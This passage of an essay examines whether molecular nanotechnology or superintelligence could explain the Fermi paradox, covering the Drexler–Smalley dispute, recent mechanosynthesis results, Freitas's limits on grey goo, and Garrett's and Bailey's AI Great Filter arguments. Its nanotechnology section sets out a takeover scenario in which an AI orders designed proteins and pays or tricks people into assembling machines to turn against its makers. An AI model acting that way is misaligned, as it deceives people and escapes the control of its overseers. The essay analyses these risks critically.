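The word "nanotechnology" now covers three very different things.

| | How it forms or builds | Can it copy itself? | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanomaterial | Chemists choose conditions in which its parts join up | No | Yes |
| Desktop nanofactory | Fixed arms and conveyors join molecules into larger and larger parts | Only if someone supplies materials and instructions | No |
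| Free-living replicator | A mobile machine builds with whatever it finds around it | Yes, without help | Only as living things |

Nanomaterials can be made with atomic precision without an assembler. Technology Networks' *Scientists Create Atomically Precise Molecular Chains to Power Next Generation Tech* describes ribbons a few atoms wide. Researchers made them by depositing two kinds of molecule on a gold surface and heating them until they joined, without positioning any molecule individually.

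Drexler described the nanofactory in letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). It would stand on a desk and contain computers, conveyors and arms of various sizes, but no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". He thought each of its smallest devices could perform about a million reactions a second.

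Even at that speed, a single arm adding one atom at a time would need 1.6 billion years to place the atoms in a gram of carbon, which number about 5 × 10^22. Making anything large therefore requires vast numbers of arms, and the practical way to get them is to have the first ones build more. Drexler expected this kind of self-copying, with nanofactories building other nanofactories.

A free-living replicator would be much harder to build than a nanofactory. It would have to find its own energy, break down whatever materials it found and carry all its instructions with it, whereas a factory can depend on purified chemicals and a power cable. A civilization could use nanofactories for thousands of years without making anything that could replicate out of control, unless somebody deliberately built it.

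### What cells already do

The ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, is the closest thing in nature to an assembler. It joins amino acids in the order specified by a strand of RNA. Drexler noted that its more than 50 different proteins can assemble themselves in a test tube. A bacterium builds a complete copy of itself, in as little as twenty minutes for some species. Molecular machines that follow stored instructions, correct errors and reproduce are therefore possible.

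But a ribosome makes only chains of amino acids, which then fold by themselves, so it never has to place a part in three dimensions. It relies on random motion in water to bring it the right amino acid. Nothing in biology builds rigid machines out of arbitrary molecules.

Drexler thought that this proved little, because evolution can produce only what it can build up in small, useful steps. He wrote that the same reasoning could lead one to conclude that nerves carry signals faster than wires. He was right that a machine's absence from nature doesn't make it impossible. But it does mean that bacteria are much better evidence for replicators that resemble bacteria than for dry, rigid machines that can make almost anything.

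### The dispute between Drexler and Smalley

The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. In a 2001 article in Scientific American that the Foresight Nanotech Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes, Smalley wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". He had two objections:

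- **Fat fingers.** How an atom reacts depends on all the atoms around it, so an assembler would need several fingers to control them. The fingers consist of atoms too, and there isn't enough room for them all.
- **Sticky fingers.** An atom may stick to the finger that carries it, and then the finger can't let go of it at the right place.

Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are already attached to their neighbours. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, do precise chemistry without fingers.

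Smalley replied that larger building blocks have more atoms to control, so they would need even more fingers. If assemblers worked like enzymes, he added, they would need water and couldn't make anything unstable in it. Biology can't make silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium. He asked what chemistry could do what enzymes do with only dry surfaces and a vacuum.

Drexler replied that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring molecules together, as water and random motion do in a cell, and would prevent most side reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were meant to react. If a reaction gave the wrong product, designers could change the tool, the angle or the target. Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but usually not the one you want. He had seen no good reason to expect more than "a very, very short list"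 of reactions to work reliably.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. Chemists make complicated molecules every day without holding each atom. Stickiness is a real constraint, but a designer can in principle meet it by choosing a tool that holds its cargo less tightly than the target will. Drexler also reported, in a 2004 letter reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, that he knew of no scientist who would endorse the claim that controlled synthesis requires water.

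Smalley's doubt about how many different reactions an assembler could perform was harder to answer. An assembler that can perform only three or four reactions can't build another assembler, and in 2003 Drexler had calculations and analogies to offer, but very few experiments.

### The 2006 assessment

The US Congress had meanwhile asked for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) concluded that it was, and also considered the more ambitious systems Drexler had proposed. It found that his arguments used accepted science, but that experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. It said that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency such systems might eventually reach could not "be reliably predicted at this time".

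The committee did not side with Smalley either. It mentioned biological molecules that work outside their usual surroundings, such as the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis, which operates in an intense electric field rather than in water. It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space with rockets and to studies of space elevators. Rockets reached orbit 54 years later, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison doesn't settle whether assemblers can be built. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

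### Placing atoms in 2025 and 2026

Most attempts to build with single atoms use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp needle just above a surface and measures the tiny current that flows across the gap. The needle can also push atoms and molecules across the surface. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) describes software that uses the needle to move carbon monoxide molecules across copper. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), an AI system arranged 37 molecules in a honeycomb pattern. It needed about 900 moves over 25 hours, and a person still had to repair the needle from time to time. The molecules only rest on the metal in a pattern and don't bond to one another to form a solid object.

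CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has come closer to what Drexler had in mind. Researchers usually don't know how the atoms at the tip of a microscope's probe are arranged. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025), Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping the roles of probe and surface. They scattered identical tall molecules over a silicon surface and gave the probe a flat silicon top. Each molecule then acts as a tip of known structure that images the probe and reacts with it. In 27 of 28 trials, a molecule removed one chosen hydrogen atom.

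Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), used the same method to add atoms. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the silicon to leave a reactive site, then lined the site up with a tool molecule carrying a pair of carbon atoms. They moved the site and the tool together at zero voltage, in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, until a bond formed. When they pulled the two apart, the tool released the carbon, which settled into the site. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93 percent). They made an X-shaped pattern of nine carbon pairs, and in other trials added a second pair on top of the first to make a chain of four atoms.

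Blue, Morin and colleagues, in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), tried the same tool on bare silicon. It left its carbon behind in only 54 percent of attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then made a tool with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of one germanium atom. It removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 kelvin (−196 °C). When one attempt left a stray silicon atom on the surface, they removed that too, which was a first simple form of error correction.

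These results count against Smalley's suggestion that controlled chemistry can't work with dry surfaces in a vacuum. On bare silicon the tool often produced the wrong reaction, as Smalley had predicted, but a different tool or a better-prepared site largely solved the problem, as Drexler had predicted. Few reactions are reliable so far. All the evidence comes from preprints by a company that hopes to sell the technology, and Blue and colleagues have not made their data public.

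The error rates are also much too high for a machine. If each step succeeds 93 percent of the time, the chance of a hundred correct steps in a row is less than one in a thousand. Even 163 successes without a failure are compatible with an error rate of almost 2 percent.

### DNA machines and designed proteins

The route through biology that Drexler proposed in 1981 has advanced further. In DNA origami, researchers fold a long strand of DNA into a chosen shape using many short strands. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) reports that the method now produces moving devices as well as fixed shapes, but that they are often not stable enough and are hard to manufacture in quantity.

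Protein design has advanced further. David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half for an AI system that predicts how proteins fold. In 2025 Baker's group reported using AI to design enzymes that carry out a reaction in several steps. Drexler was right that engineers would learn to design proteins that fold as planned. However, these proteins work in water and fold by themselves, much as natural ones do, and nobody has used them to build the second generation of stiff, dry machines.

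### What no laboratory has shown

No laboratory has built a molecular arm that can pick up different tools and place atoms under program control. In the Ottawa experiments, a full-sized microscope does the positioning, at −196 °C or below, and each new carbon pair comes from a fresh tool molecule. Nobody has made a gear, a bearing or any other moving part by mechanosynthesis, and making the largest structures so far involved adding or removing at most a few dozen atoms. No artificial assembler has made any component of another assembler.

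Speed is a further obstacle. A cube measuring a ten-thousandth of a millimetre on each side, smaller than most bacteria, holds roughly a hundred million atoms. The Oak Ridge system takes about a minute for a single move, and building the cube at one atom a minute would take 190 years. Drexler considered a million steps a second possible, which would cut the time to less than two minutes, but nobody has demonstrated mechanosynthesis at anything close to that speed.

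## How molecular nanotechnology is argued to end a civilization

People who fear molecular nanotechnology describe three ways a working assembler, if someone builds one, could destroy a civilization. Machines that copy themselves could consume the living world, states or small groups could use the technology as a weapon, or a superintelligence could design the machines and use them against its makers.

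### Runaway replication

According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the physicist Freeman Dyson was perhaps one of the first scientists to worry publicly about self-reproducing machines, in a 1972 lecture. Drexler made the worry famous in *Engines of Creation*, warning that tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He added that such machines need not be grey or gooey, and that the name "grey goo" was meant to suggest that machines able to wipe out all life might be less inspiring than a weed.

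Drexler's arithmetic, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes, starts with one replicator in a bottle of prepared chemicals. It consists of a billion atoms and puts a million in place each second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium in good conditions. Each copy then starts making copies too, and the number of machines is

$$N = 2^{t/\tau}$$

where t is the time since the start and τ is the copying time. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which allows 36 doublings and gives about 69 billion machines.

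The 69 billion replicators would together weigh about a milligram. A little over eight hours later they would weigh a tonne, and if they never ran out of material, they would outweigh the Earth about 38 hours after the start. Most of the growth comes at the end, so they could be easy to overlook until shortly before their population became enormous.

In reality the bottle would soon run dry. Drexler's example shows how fast replicators could multiply when they have everything they need, but not how fast they could in a forest.

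### What would slow replicators down

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas 2000) was the first attempt to quantify how self-copying machines could consume life on Earth. Freitas estimated that the smallest machine able to live off natural material would need about 70 million atoms and take at least 100 seconds to copy itself. All life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, about 23 percent of it carbon, which he expected to be the replicators' main ingredient. If nothing slowed them down, the descendants of a single machine could use up all this carbon in about two hours.

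Replicators drifting on the wind at ten metres a second would take about a month to reach the far side of the planet, but releasing them in many places at once would remove most of that delay.

Replicators would also need energy, so Freitas did not expect them to consume the planet itself. A cubic metre of rock yields less than a millionth of a watt from natural radioactivity, but he expected a cubic metre of working nanomachines to need at least 100,000 watts. Living things are a much better target because they supply both carbon and fuel. Even they might not supply enough fuel, since diamond-like machines store several times as much energy per unit volume as most organic matter. The replicators might therefore have to leave some of the carbon unused, but they would still kill the organisms that contained it.

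A shortage of some chemical elements could slow replication. The machine parts that engineers had designed on paper by 2000 were between 3.65 and 7.98 percent sulphur by weight, but the human body, which Freitas treated as typical of living things, contains only about 0.2 percent. A replicator built to those designs would have to wait for sulphur, and copying would take 19 to 41 times as long. A shortage of iron similarly holds back plankton in the open ocean. But a fortyfold delay would only stretch two hours to three or four days, and a better design might need less sulphur.

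The tightest limit is waste heat. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 million joules, roughly five times as much as burning a kilogram of wood. The Earth can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to become warmer to radiate more:

$$\frac{E}{t} + P_{\text{sun}} = 4\pi R^2 \varepsilon \sigma T^4$$

On the left, E is the heat that the replicators release during their last doubling, t is how long that doubling takes, and $P_{\text{sun}}$ is the heat that arrives from the Sun each second. On the right, R is the Earth's radius, T is its average surface temperature measured from absolute zero, ε describes how well the surface radiates, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. If t gets shorter, T rises. Freitas's simple model gives the Earth an average temperature of about 8 °C without replicators. The table shows how hot the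 planet would get for different values of t.

| Average surface temperature | Shortest possible last doubling |
|---|---|
| 12 °C | 19 months |
| 27 °C | 4 months |
| 47 °C | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 100 °C | 12 days |

Fast replicators would reach this limit early. To keep the average temperature at 27 °C, machines that could copy themselves in 100 seconds would have to slow down once they had converted only a thousandth of one percent of living matter. The 17 doublings needed to convert the rest would take about seven months.

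Freitas concluded that replicators could not be both fast and hard to detect. Replicators that warmed the planet by only 4 °C, which he thought climatologists would notice at once, would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would appear sooner as hot spots on infrared satellite images. Replicators slow enough to escape thermal monitoring would need many years, and plants might grow back faster than the machines could consume them. He estimated that regrowth could offset annual losses of at least 0.4 percent of all living matter, and perhaps as much as 10 percent.

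These figures depend heavily on how much energy the machines waste. Drexler calculated that assembly might in theory release only 0.1 million joules per kilogram, a thousand times less. The last doubling could then take about 17 minutes without boiling the oceans. Nobody has a design that efficient, and Freitas doubted that early machines would do much better than plants, which use about 38 million joules to fix a kilogram of carbon. But a civilization that survives its first, inefficient replicators may face much more efficient ones a few centuries later. Even when heat makes replicators detectable, someone still has to destroy them.

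A more basic obstacle may be that a replicator can be versatile or fast, but not both, as Szabo suspects in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*. Bacteria multiply quickly because other organisms supply much of what they need. He suggests that the simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows very slowly. If he is right, Freitas's machine that eats everything and copies itself in 100 seconds is impossible, and the heat limit hardly matters. However, Szabo's evidence comes entirely from living things, which evolved and were not designed for this purpose.

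### Replicators that live on air, rock or the seabed

Freitas also considered replicators that would first multiply on something other than living matter. Some might feed on methane and carbon dioxide at the bottom of the sea. He calculated that they would noticeably warm the water there before using a billionth of the carbon. Others might build themselves from rock and run on sunlight. Even if they covered all the land, they would need about two and a half years to match the weight of all living things.

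Airborne replicators would leave much less time. They would be made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen taken from the air, and would run on sunlight. A thick enough cloud of them would block out the Sun, so they would not need to consume living things. Freitas thought such a machine would be very difficult to build, but he calculated that the descendants of a single one could darken the whole sky in two days. Instruments could detect them when they blocked about one percent of the light, and total darkness would follow three and a half hours later.

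More sensitive instruments would add only hours of warning, because the machines' population grows exponentially. Freitas thought that sufficiently discriminating dust monitors might detect the machines at one hundred-millionth of the number needed to darken the sky. Each hundredfold improvement in sensitivity adds only three and a half hours, so even these monitors would give about 14 hours' warning.

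Freitas proposed removing the replicators with a fleet of tiny robots that would sink through the air with fine nets and could sweep the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. The robots would not copy themselves, and launching 88 kilograms of them from each of a million sites would be enough. He added that the replicators would multiply much more slowly once they blocked one another's sunlight, which would give the defenders a chance to catch up. He concluded that every scenario he had examined allowed early detection. That conclusion is optimistic in this case, because the fleet would have to be ready before anyone released the replicators. Nobody could design and build it in a few hours.

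### Factories that cannot run wild

It is hard to see why anyone would build a free-living replicator for ordinary purposes. The ability to find and digest its own food would make a nanofactory more expensive without making it better at manufacturing. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that talk of runaway machines had hampered rational debate about nanotechnology. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a paper he had just published with Chris Phoenix, argued that systems that do not replicate themselves can manufacture things more simply and efficiently.

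Bostrom mentioned further safeguards that manufacturers could add: machines that need a rare chemical not found in nature, machines that work only in sealed containers, and designs in which almost any copying error would stop the machine from working. The last safeguard also addresses the worry that replicators might evolve. Bacteria evolve because many of their copying errors are harmless and a few are useful. If a machine checked its instructions before using them and shut down if they had changed, natural selection would have very few variants to act on.

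This is a strong argument against accidental grey goo as an explanation for why we see no other civilizations. Nearly every civilization would have to make the same avoidable mistake and spend extra money to make it. But the argument does not apply to someone who wants a dangerous replicator, because they would leave the safeguards out.

Bostrom also warned that accident and intention can be hard to separate. People could have used nuclear technology only in reactors that cannot destroy the planet, but they also built thousands of nuclear weapons and kept them ready to launch, which made an accidental war possible. Armies might likewise want nanotechnology for purposes that no safe design could serve. A state might even make its weapons hard to control on purpose, so that enemies would be more afraid to provoke it.

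### Weapons and arms races

In 2002 Bostrom ranked sudden causes of extinction, placing deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and accidental misuse sixth, and offered the order as a basis for discussion. Good engineering can prevent accidents, but it does not stop an attacker. He also thought that a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to develop than an effective defence against it, so there would probably be a dangerous period when the weapon existed without the defence.

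It might also be hard to keep the weapon from people who would use it. A state that wants nuclear weapons needs rare radioactive materials and large plants, which inspectors can look for. Bostrom expected that a nanotechnology weapon would need neither. If a million people could each make such a weapon, one person willing to use it would be enough. Very few people have wanted to kill everyone, and fewer still would have had the skill, but they would need less skill if the technology automated most of the work.

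Before that stage, the greater danger may come from states. Drexler thought that the fear of grey goo had distracted people from strategic competition. Bostrom reported an argument that nanotechnology would make rivalries unstable in two ways, and to a greater degree than nuclear weapons did:

- **Arms-race instability** means that each side has a strong reason to keep building more weapons, whatever the other does.
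- **Crisis instability** means that each side has a strong reason to attack first.

Exponential production could give rival states a reason to attack first. Suppose two states have factories that build more factories, and each state's capacity doubles every week. If one state starts ten weeks before the other, it has about a thousand times as much capacity. A state that falls slightly behind can therefore expect to be helpless within months, which gives it a reason to attack while it still can. The leader can foresee this, so it has a reason to attack before its rival does. Each side might prefer peace if it could trust the other. In practice, shortages of materials, energy or space would stop the doubling early, so the gap would probably be smaller. But neither state could easily see how much capacity the other had, so on the brink of war each would have to act on what it feared.

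Nuclear deterrence has worked partly because an attacker could expect the victim to know who had launched the missiles. A microscopic weapon made of common elements might have no obvious origin, and it could do its damage long after its release. The victim might then retaliate against the wrong country, or an attacker might expect to escape retaliation. Investigators could sometimes trace a weapon by its design, as they trace computer viruses, but a government under attack might retaliate before they finished.

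Like a nuclear war, a war fought with nanotechnology would explain why we see no other civilizations only if nobody survived to rebuild. Self-copying weapons would make that more likely because they would not run out. An arms race could also provide the motive for building self-copying machines that is missing from the accidental grey goo scenario, since a losing state might see a use for them that no manufacturer would.

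### Active shields

Drexler proposed an active shield as a defence, a system of machines that would patrol the environment and destroy dangerous replicators, much as an immune system destroys bacteria. Freitas gave three reasons to think that defenders could win. Defenders can build and position their machines in advance. Their machines only have to fight, while the replicators must also feed, copy themselves and hide. Finally, disabling a complicated machine usually takes less effort than building one.

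He pointed out that an attacker could weaken the second and third advantages by letting the replicators multiply quietly and then switching them all from copying to destroying. The defenders would then have only their preparation to rely on, so they would need to find the replicators before the switch.

That would require a great deal of surveillance, though perhaps not an impossible amount. Freitas calculated that about 10^21 microscopic machines could inspect every living cell on Earth, apart from bacteria, about once a year. Together they would fill about 1,000 cubic metres, less than half an Olympic swimming pool, and use about 0.1 percent as much power as humanity did at the time. His estimate assumes that the machines could recognize every dangerous device, including new designs intended to evade detection.

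In *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, a 1997 email exchange, Bostrom asked whether anyone had studied active shields, and Anders Sandberg replied that immune systems do a fairly good job but use considerable energy. Sandberg thought shields were feasible but unlikely to be perfect. An imperfect shield would be enough against most weapons, but a replicator that gets through can multiply until it overwhelms whatever is left.

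The shield itself could also be dangerous. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* argues that a nanotechnology immune system would have to be in place before the threat appeared and be able to detect even small numbers of hidden replicators. It might need to copy itself to keep up with them. The computer scientist Bill Joy objected that such a shield could attack the living world, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. Freitas partly avoided this problem by preferring defensive machines that could not copy themselves, but these machines would still have to tell replicators from spores, bacteria and dust. A rival state might also doubt that a planet-wide fleet of microscopic machines was purely defensive.

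The alternative is to stop people from building the technology. Joy proposed in 2000 that humanity relinquish dangerous technologies, including nanotechnology, and the campaign organization ETC later called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until safety issues had been dealt with (Hughes 2007, *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*). Freitas and Ralph Merkle reply in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that a ban would fail and make the world more dangerous, because it would mainly slow the responsible groups who would otherwise develop defences.

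Their argument is more convincing against a ban on all research than against a ban on particular machines. Freitas had recommended an immediate international moratorium on experiments with artificial replicators that forage for themselves, but he would have let computer simulations continue. He also wanted satellites to watch for hot spots and a long-term research programme on defences. A ban on free-living replicators would do industry little harm if Phoenix and Drexler are right that factories don't need them. But it would be hard to enforce if the equipment is small and common, and even a well-enforced ban would leave a civilization less experienced with the weapon if somebody built one secretly.

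Whether nanotechnology could explain why we see no other civilizations depends heavily on the balance between attack and defence. Replicators could end nearly all civilizations if every one goes through a long period in which replicators are easy to make and impossible to stop. Civilizations that build working shields first, or watch their laboratories closely enough, survive. Bostrom's claim that attack would be easier than defence is plausible for the first few years, but the arguments so far do not show that it would be true on almost every planet.

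### An AI that designs the machines

A superintelligence might develop molecular nanotechnology much sooner than people would. In his 2008 paper, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learns to design proteins, orders them from commercial laboratories over the internet, and pays or tricks someone into mixing them. The proteins form a primitive molecular machine that follows the AI's instructions. The AI uses it to build successively better machines until it has full molecular nanotechnology. Drexler proposed essentially the same route through biology in 1981, with human engineers instead of an AI.

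A common objection is that an AI in a data centre has no hands. In this scenario, the AI would need only a few people to do routine work at the start, and they would not have to know what they were making. Once it had its own molecular machines, it would no longer need their help.

Yudkowsky also thought an AI would want faster tools because it might think much faster than its makers. A mind that worked a million times as fast as a human one would experience a year of thought in about 31 seconds. A week's wait for a laboratory to send a sample would feel like roughly 19,000 years.

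But that example also shows why speed of thought may not be enough, because the laboratory work still takes a week. A clever designer can't make molecules react faster, and a designer who doesn't know how a new tool will behave has to try it. In the recent Ottawa experiments, a tool that worked well on one silicon surface often pulled atoms out of another.

A better designer could reduce the number of experiments needed. The AI system that predicts how proteins fold has already done this for biologists. But it learned from protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, so its success does not show that thought can replace experiment. No comparable measurements exist for dry, rigid molecular machines. An AI would have to gather much of this data first, although it could run many experiments at once and choose them well.

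The need for experiments makes it less likely that an AI could build such machines within days and take everyone by surprise. A longer programme would need more equipment, deliveries and helpers, so somebody might notice it. The delay would not protect a civilization that failed to notice or that willingly gave the AI its laboratories.

Some people go further and argue that grey goo would be impossible without AI. A machine that spread through forests, cities and oceans would have to find and recognize many different materials and decide what to do with each. People would also fight back, perhaps with machines of their own. On this view, a replicator would need intelligence to defeat a whole civilization, though it could cause a terrible disaster without it.

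The argument is right that a replicator would have to cope with variety and resistance, but the intelligence needn't be inside the replicator. Bacteria have spread almost everywhere without thinking, and a computer virus can exploit a weakness that only its author understands. A replicator could also avoid most of the variety. Freitas's airborne machines would need only sunlight and a few common gases, and they would not have to outwit anyone if they darkened the sky before defenders were ready.

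It is more plausible that only a superintelligence could design such a replicator. Freitas expected the design to take a long, deliberate effort even for people who already had assemblers. If a superintelligence is always needed, nanotechnology would be one way a superintelligence might destroy its makers, rather than a separate explanation for why we see no other civilizations. The superintelligence might also survive, with machines that could build almost anything it needed to leave the planet.

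## The view that superintelligence stops nearly all civilizations on their home planet

Superintelligence might end civilizations because it arrives while all their members still live on one planet. Garrett (2024) argued in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that this happens because AI advances much faster than spaceflight. Michael Garrett is a radio astronomer who directs the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics at the University of Manchester.

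### Garrett's argument

Garrett assumed that other civilizations arise in the Milky Way and that they develop AI, and later superintelligence, as a natural part of their technical progress. He thought this could kill them, either because AI weapons could escalate a war between rival groups or because a superintelligence could eliminate makers it had no use for. He doubted that merging with machines would save them, because a superintelligence would gain little from a biological partner that needs so much maintenance.

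Garrett thought both dangers would become much less severe once a species lived on several widely separated worlds, since a disaster on one would leave the others. The outcome therefore depends on whether superintelligence or settlement comes first. AI is mainly a problem of computation, and each improvement can help with the next. Spaceflight is limited by energy, materials and a hostile environment, and it also raises unsolved problems of medicine, supply and government. Garrett thought superintelligence might be only a few decades away, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet could take many decades or centuries.

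The argument is strongest when it is based on physics rather than human habits. For any species, copying a program takes almost no resources, whereas a rocket burns many kilograms of propellant for each kilogram it lifts off a planet like Earth. Ćirković objected that disasters on separate planets need a common cause, and this physical difference is a plausible one.

### One or two civilizations in the Galaxy

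Garrett put his estimate of how long civilizations last into the Drake equation. He took the product of the three astronomical terms to be about 0.1, and used 0.1 for the product of the terms for life, intelligence and technology as well. He called the second figure highly optimistic and noted that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. The result is

$$N \approx 0.1 \times 0.1 \times L = 0.01\,L$$

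In other words, one new civilization with radio appears in the Galaxy every century. If AI destroys each one before it can settle a second planet, L is about 100 to 200 years, and N is one or two. In an article for The Conversation, Garrett gave a lifespan of less than 100 years, counting from 1960, when humanity became able to exchange signals between the stars, to about 2040, when he expected superintelligence. A lifespan of 80 years makes N equal to 0.8, so the Galaxy would often contain no civilization.

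Radio astronomers would be unlikely to find so few civilizations. Garrett pointed out that large telescopes see only a small part of the sky at a time, and that a search would need a view of nearly the whole sky. He is right, but this also makes the silence weak evidence for his value of L. In Crawford's example, radio searches could have missed a thousand civilizations, which is the number Garrett's formula gives if L is 100,000 years. We therefore can't tell from radio silence whether civilizations typically broadcast for 200 years or 100,000.

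Garrett also estimated a typical lifespan, but the Drake equation uses the average. If one in every million civilizations survived for a billion years, N would rise from 2 to 12.

The absence of settlers is better evidence than radio silence, but it makes the argument much harder to defend. If one civilization arises each century, 100 million arise over ten billion years. In Garrett's scenario "almost all" of them collapse, but to explain the absence of settlers, fewer than one in 100 million could escape. The lower rates that biologists suggest would allow a larger fraction to escape, but they would also make the Galaxy nearly empty whether or not AI is dangerous.

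### Bailey's second species

Mark Bailey of the National Intelligence University had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier, mostly by elimination, in *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (2023), which he wrote for American intelligence analysts. He cited an estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that natural causes have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year, and probably less than 1 in 87,000. Even at the higher figure, a species would have a 93 percent chance of surviving for a thousand years. Natural disasters would therefore stop few civilizations while they were learning to live in space.

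Bailey thought a filter would have to act too quickly for an intelligent species to respond, so he set climate change aside. He also thought nuclear weapons were an unlikely filter, because they are hard to build, states largely control them, and humanity has survived them so far. That left technologies that are harder to control and whose risks people often underestimate, and he considered AI a good example.

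His treatment of nuclear weapons is weak by his own standards. Earlier in the essay, he explained that survivors tend to underestimate disasters because nobody is left to study the ones that kill everyone. This bias applies to nuclear war as much as to asteroids. A filter also doesn't have to be fast, since a civilization could lose control gradually.

More usefully, Bailey explained why machines built by very different creatures might behave alike. He compared advanced AI to a second intelligent species on the same planet. Modern humans interbred with the Neanderthals, killed them and possibly ate them, and he suggested that a planet may have room for only one most intelligent species. He then applied Bostrom's orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses to alien machines, and concluded that they too would tend to compete with their makers.

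The comparison with Neanderthals is imperfect because they did not design modern humans and could not inspect us or switch us off. But if the argument about goals is sound, it applies on any planet. It is less certain that nearly all civilizations would build such a machine, since that depends on the civilization.

### What might be peculiar to humans

The safest premise is that computation is useful. A species that builds radio telescopes has to calculate, and faster calculating machines are useful at every stage, from keeping accounts to steering ships. A species with no interest in computers would probably never reach other planets, let alone fill the Galaxy.

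This does not show that every species would build a superintelligence. People landed on the Moon in 1969 with computers far weaker than a modern phone. Another species might settle its neighbouring planets with programs that navigate and run life support, without ever trying to build a machine that could do science by itself.

Competition is also likely to be common, because natural selection favours organisms that outdo their rivals. But Garrett relied on the more specific claims that some nations would break any agreement on AI and that so many people work on the technology that supervision would be very difficult. A species with a single stable government, or one whose members cooperate as closely as bees in a hive, might enforce restrictions much more easily. It would have to maintain them only until it had self-sustaining settlements elsewhere. Still, even a single government has factions,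 and a ban that must last 500 years has to survive many changes of leadership.

Garrett thought it probable that all technical civilizations would badly misjudge the effects of AI. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) questions the word "probable", which it calls "soaked in our own outlook". Humans, at least, have foreseen the possible danger. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, long before anyone could have caused one, and Garrett himself published a warning in advance. But humans have not stopped developing AI, largely because each developer fears that others would continue, so foresight may be of little use to a species that competes as we do.

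The slowness of spaceflight depends partly on the home planet. The rocket equation shows how much heavier a rocket must be with its propellant than without it:

$$\frac{m_{\text{full}}}{m_{\text{empty}}} = e^{\Delta v / v_e}$$

Here Δv is the total change in speed the flight requires, and $v_e$ is the exhaust speed. Reaching orbit from Earth takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including what the rocket loses to air resistance and gravity. If the exhaust leaves at 3.5 kilometres a second, the rocket must weigh about 15 times as much full as empty. From Mars, where about 4.1 kilometres a second is enough, the ratio is about 3. On a heavier planet that required 14 kilometres a second, it would be 55.

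Inhabitants of a small planet could reach orbit with much simpler rockets than ours, and some might have another habitable world nearby. Simpler rockets would matter less if the main difficulty is keeping a population alive for generations in sealed habitats. But a species that tolerates radiation, or can lie dormant for years, would find space less hostile than we do.

### Molecular nanotechnology as a common discovery

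Molecular nanotechnology may be the kind of discovery Bostrom had in mind, one that every advanced civilization eventually makes. Chemical bonds work the same way everywhere, and any species made of cells, or something like them, has working molecular machines to study.

A civilization has much less incentive to work toward an assembler than toward AI. Almost every improvement in computing has been useful in its own right, so companies have had a reason to pay for the next one. Forty-five years after Drexler's first paper on molecular machines, no industry depends on mechanosynthesis. A civilization could easily lose interest at this stage, or decide that ordinary factories and engineered microbes are good enough. If it did build nanofactories, it would have no industrial need for replicators that live in the wild.

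A civilization could also launch self-replicating probes into space before it died. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) mentions arguments that self-replication technology is not itself a Great Filter. It adds that if the filter comes only after civilizations develop this technology, the probes make that filter irrelevant to the Fermi observation.

This reply works only if a civilization builds probes before it builds a weapon, and a probe that can mine an asteroid and copy itself is probably harder to make than a replicator that eats plants. But the reply shows that nanotechnology would have to destroy civilizations in the period after they can make destructive replicators and before they can launch useful ones. Nobody has shown that most civilizations go through such a period, let alone nearly all. Superintelligence is the better candidate for a discovery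 that civilizations commonly make, although a superintelligence might then develop nanotechnology itself.

### AI and crewed spaceflight in late 2026

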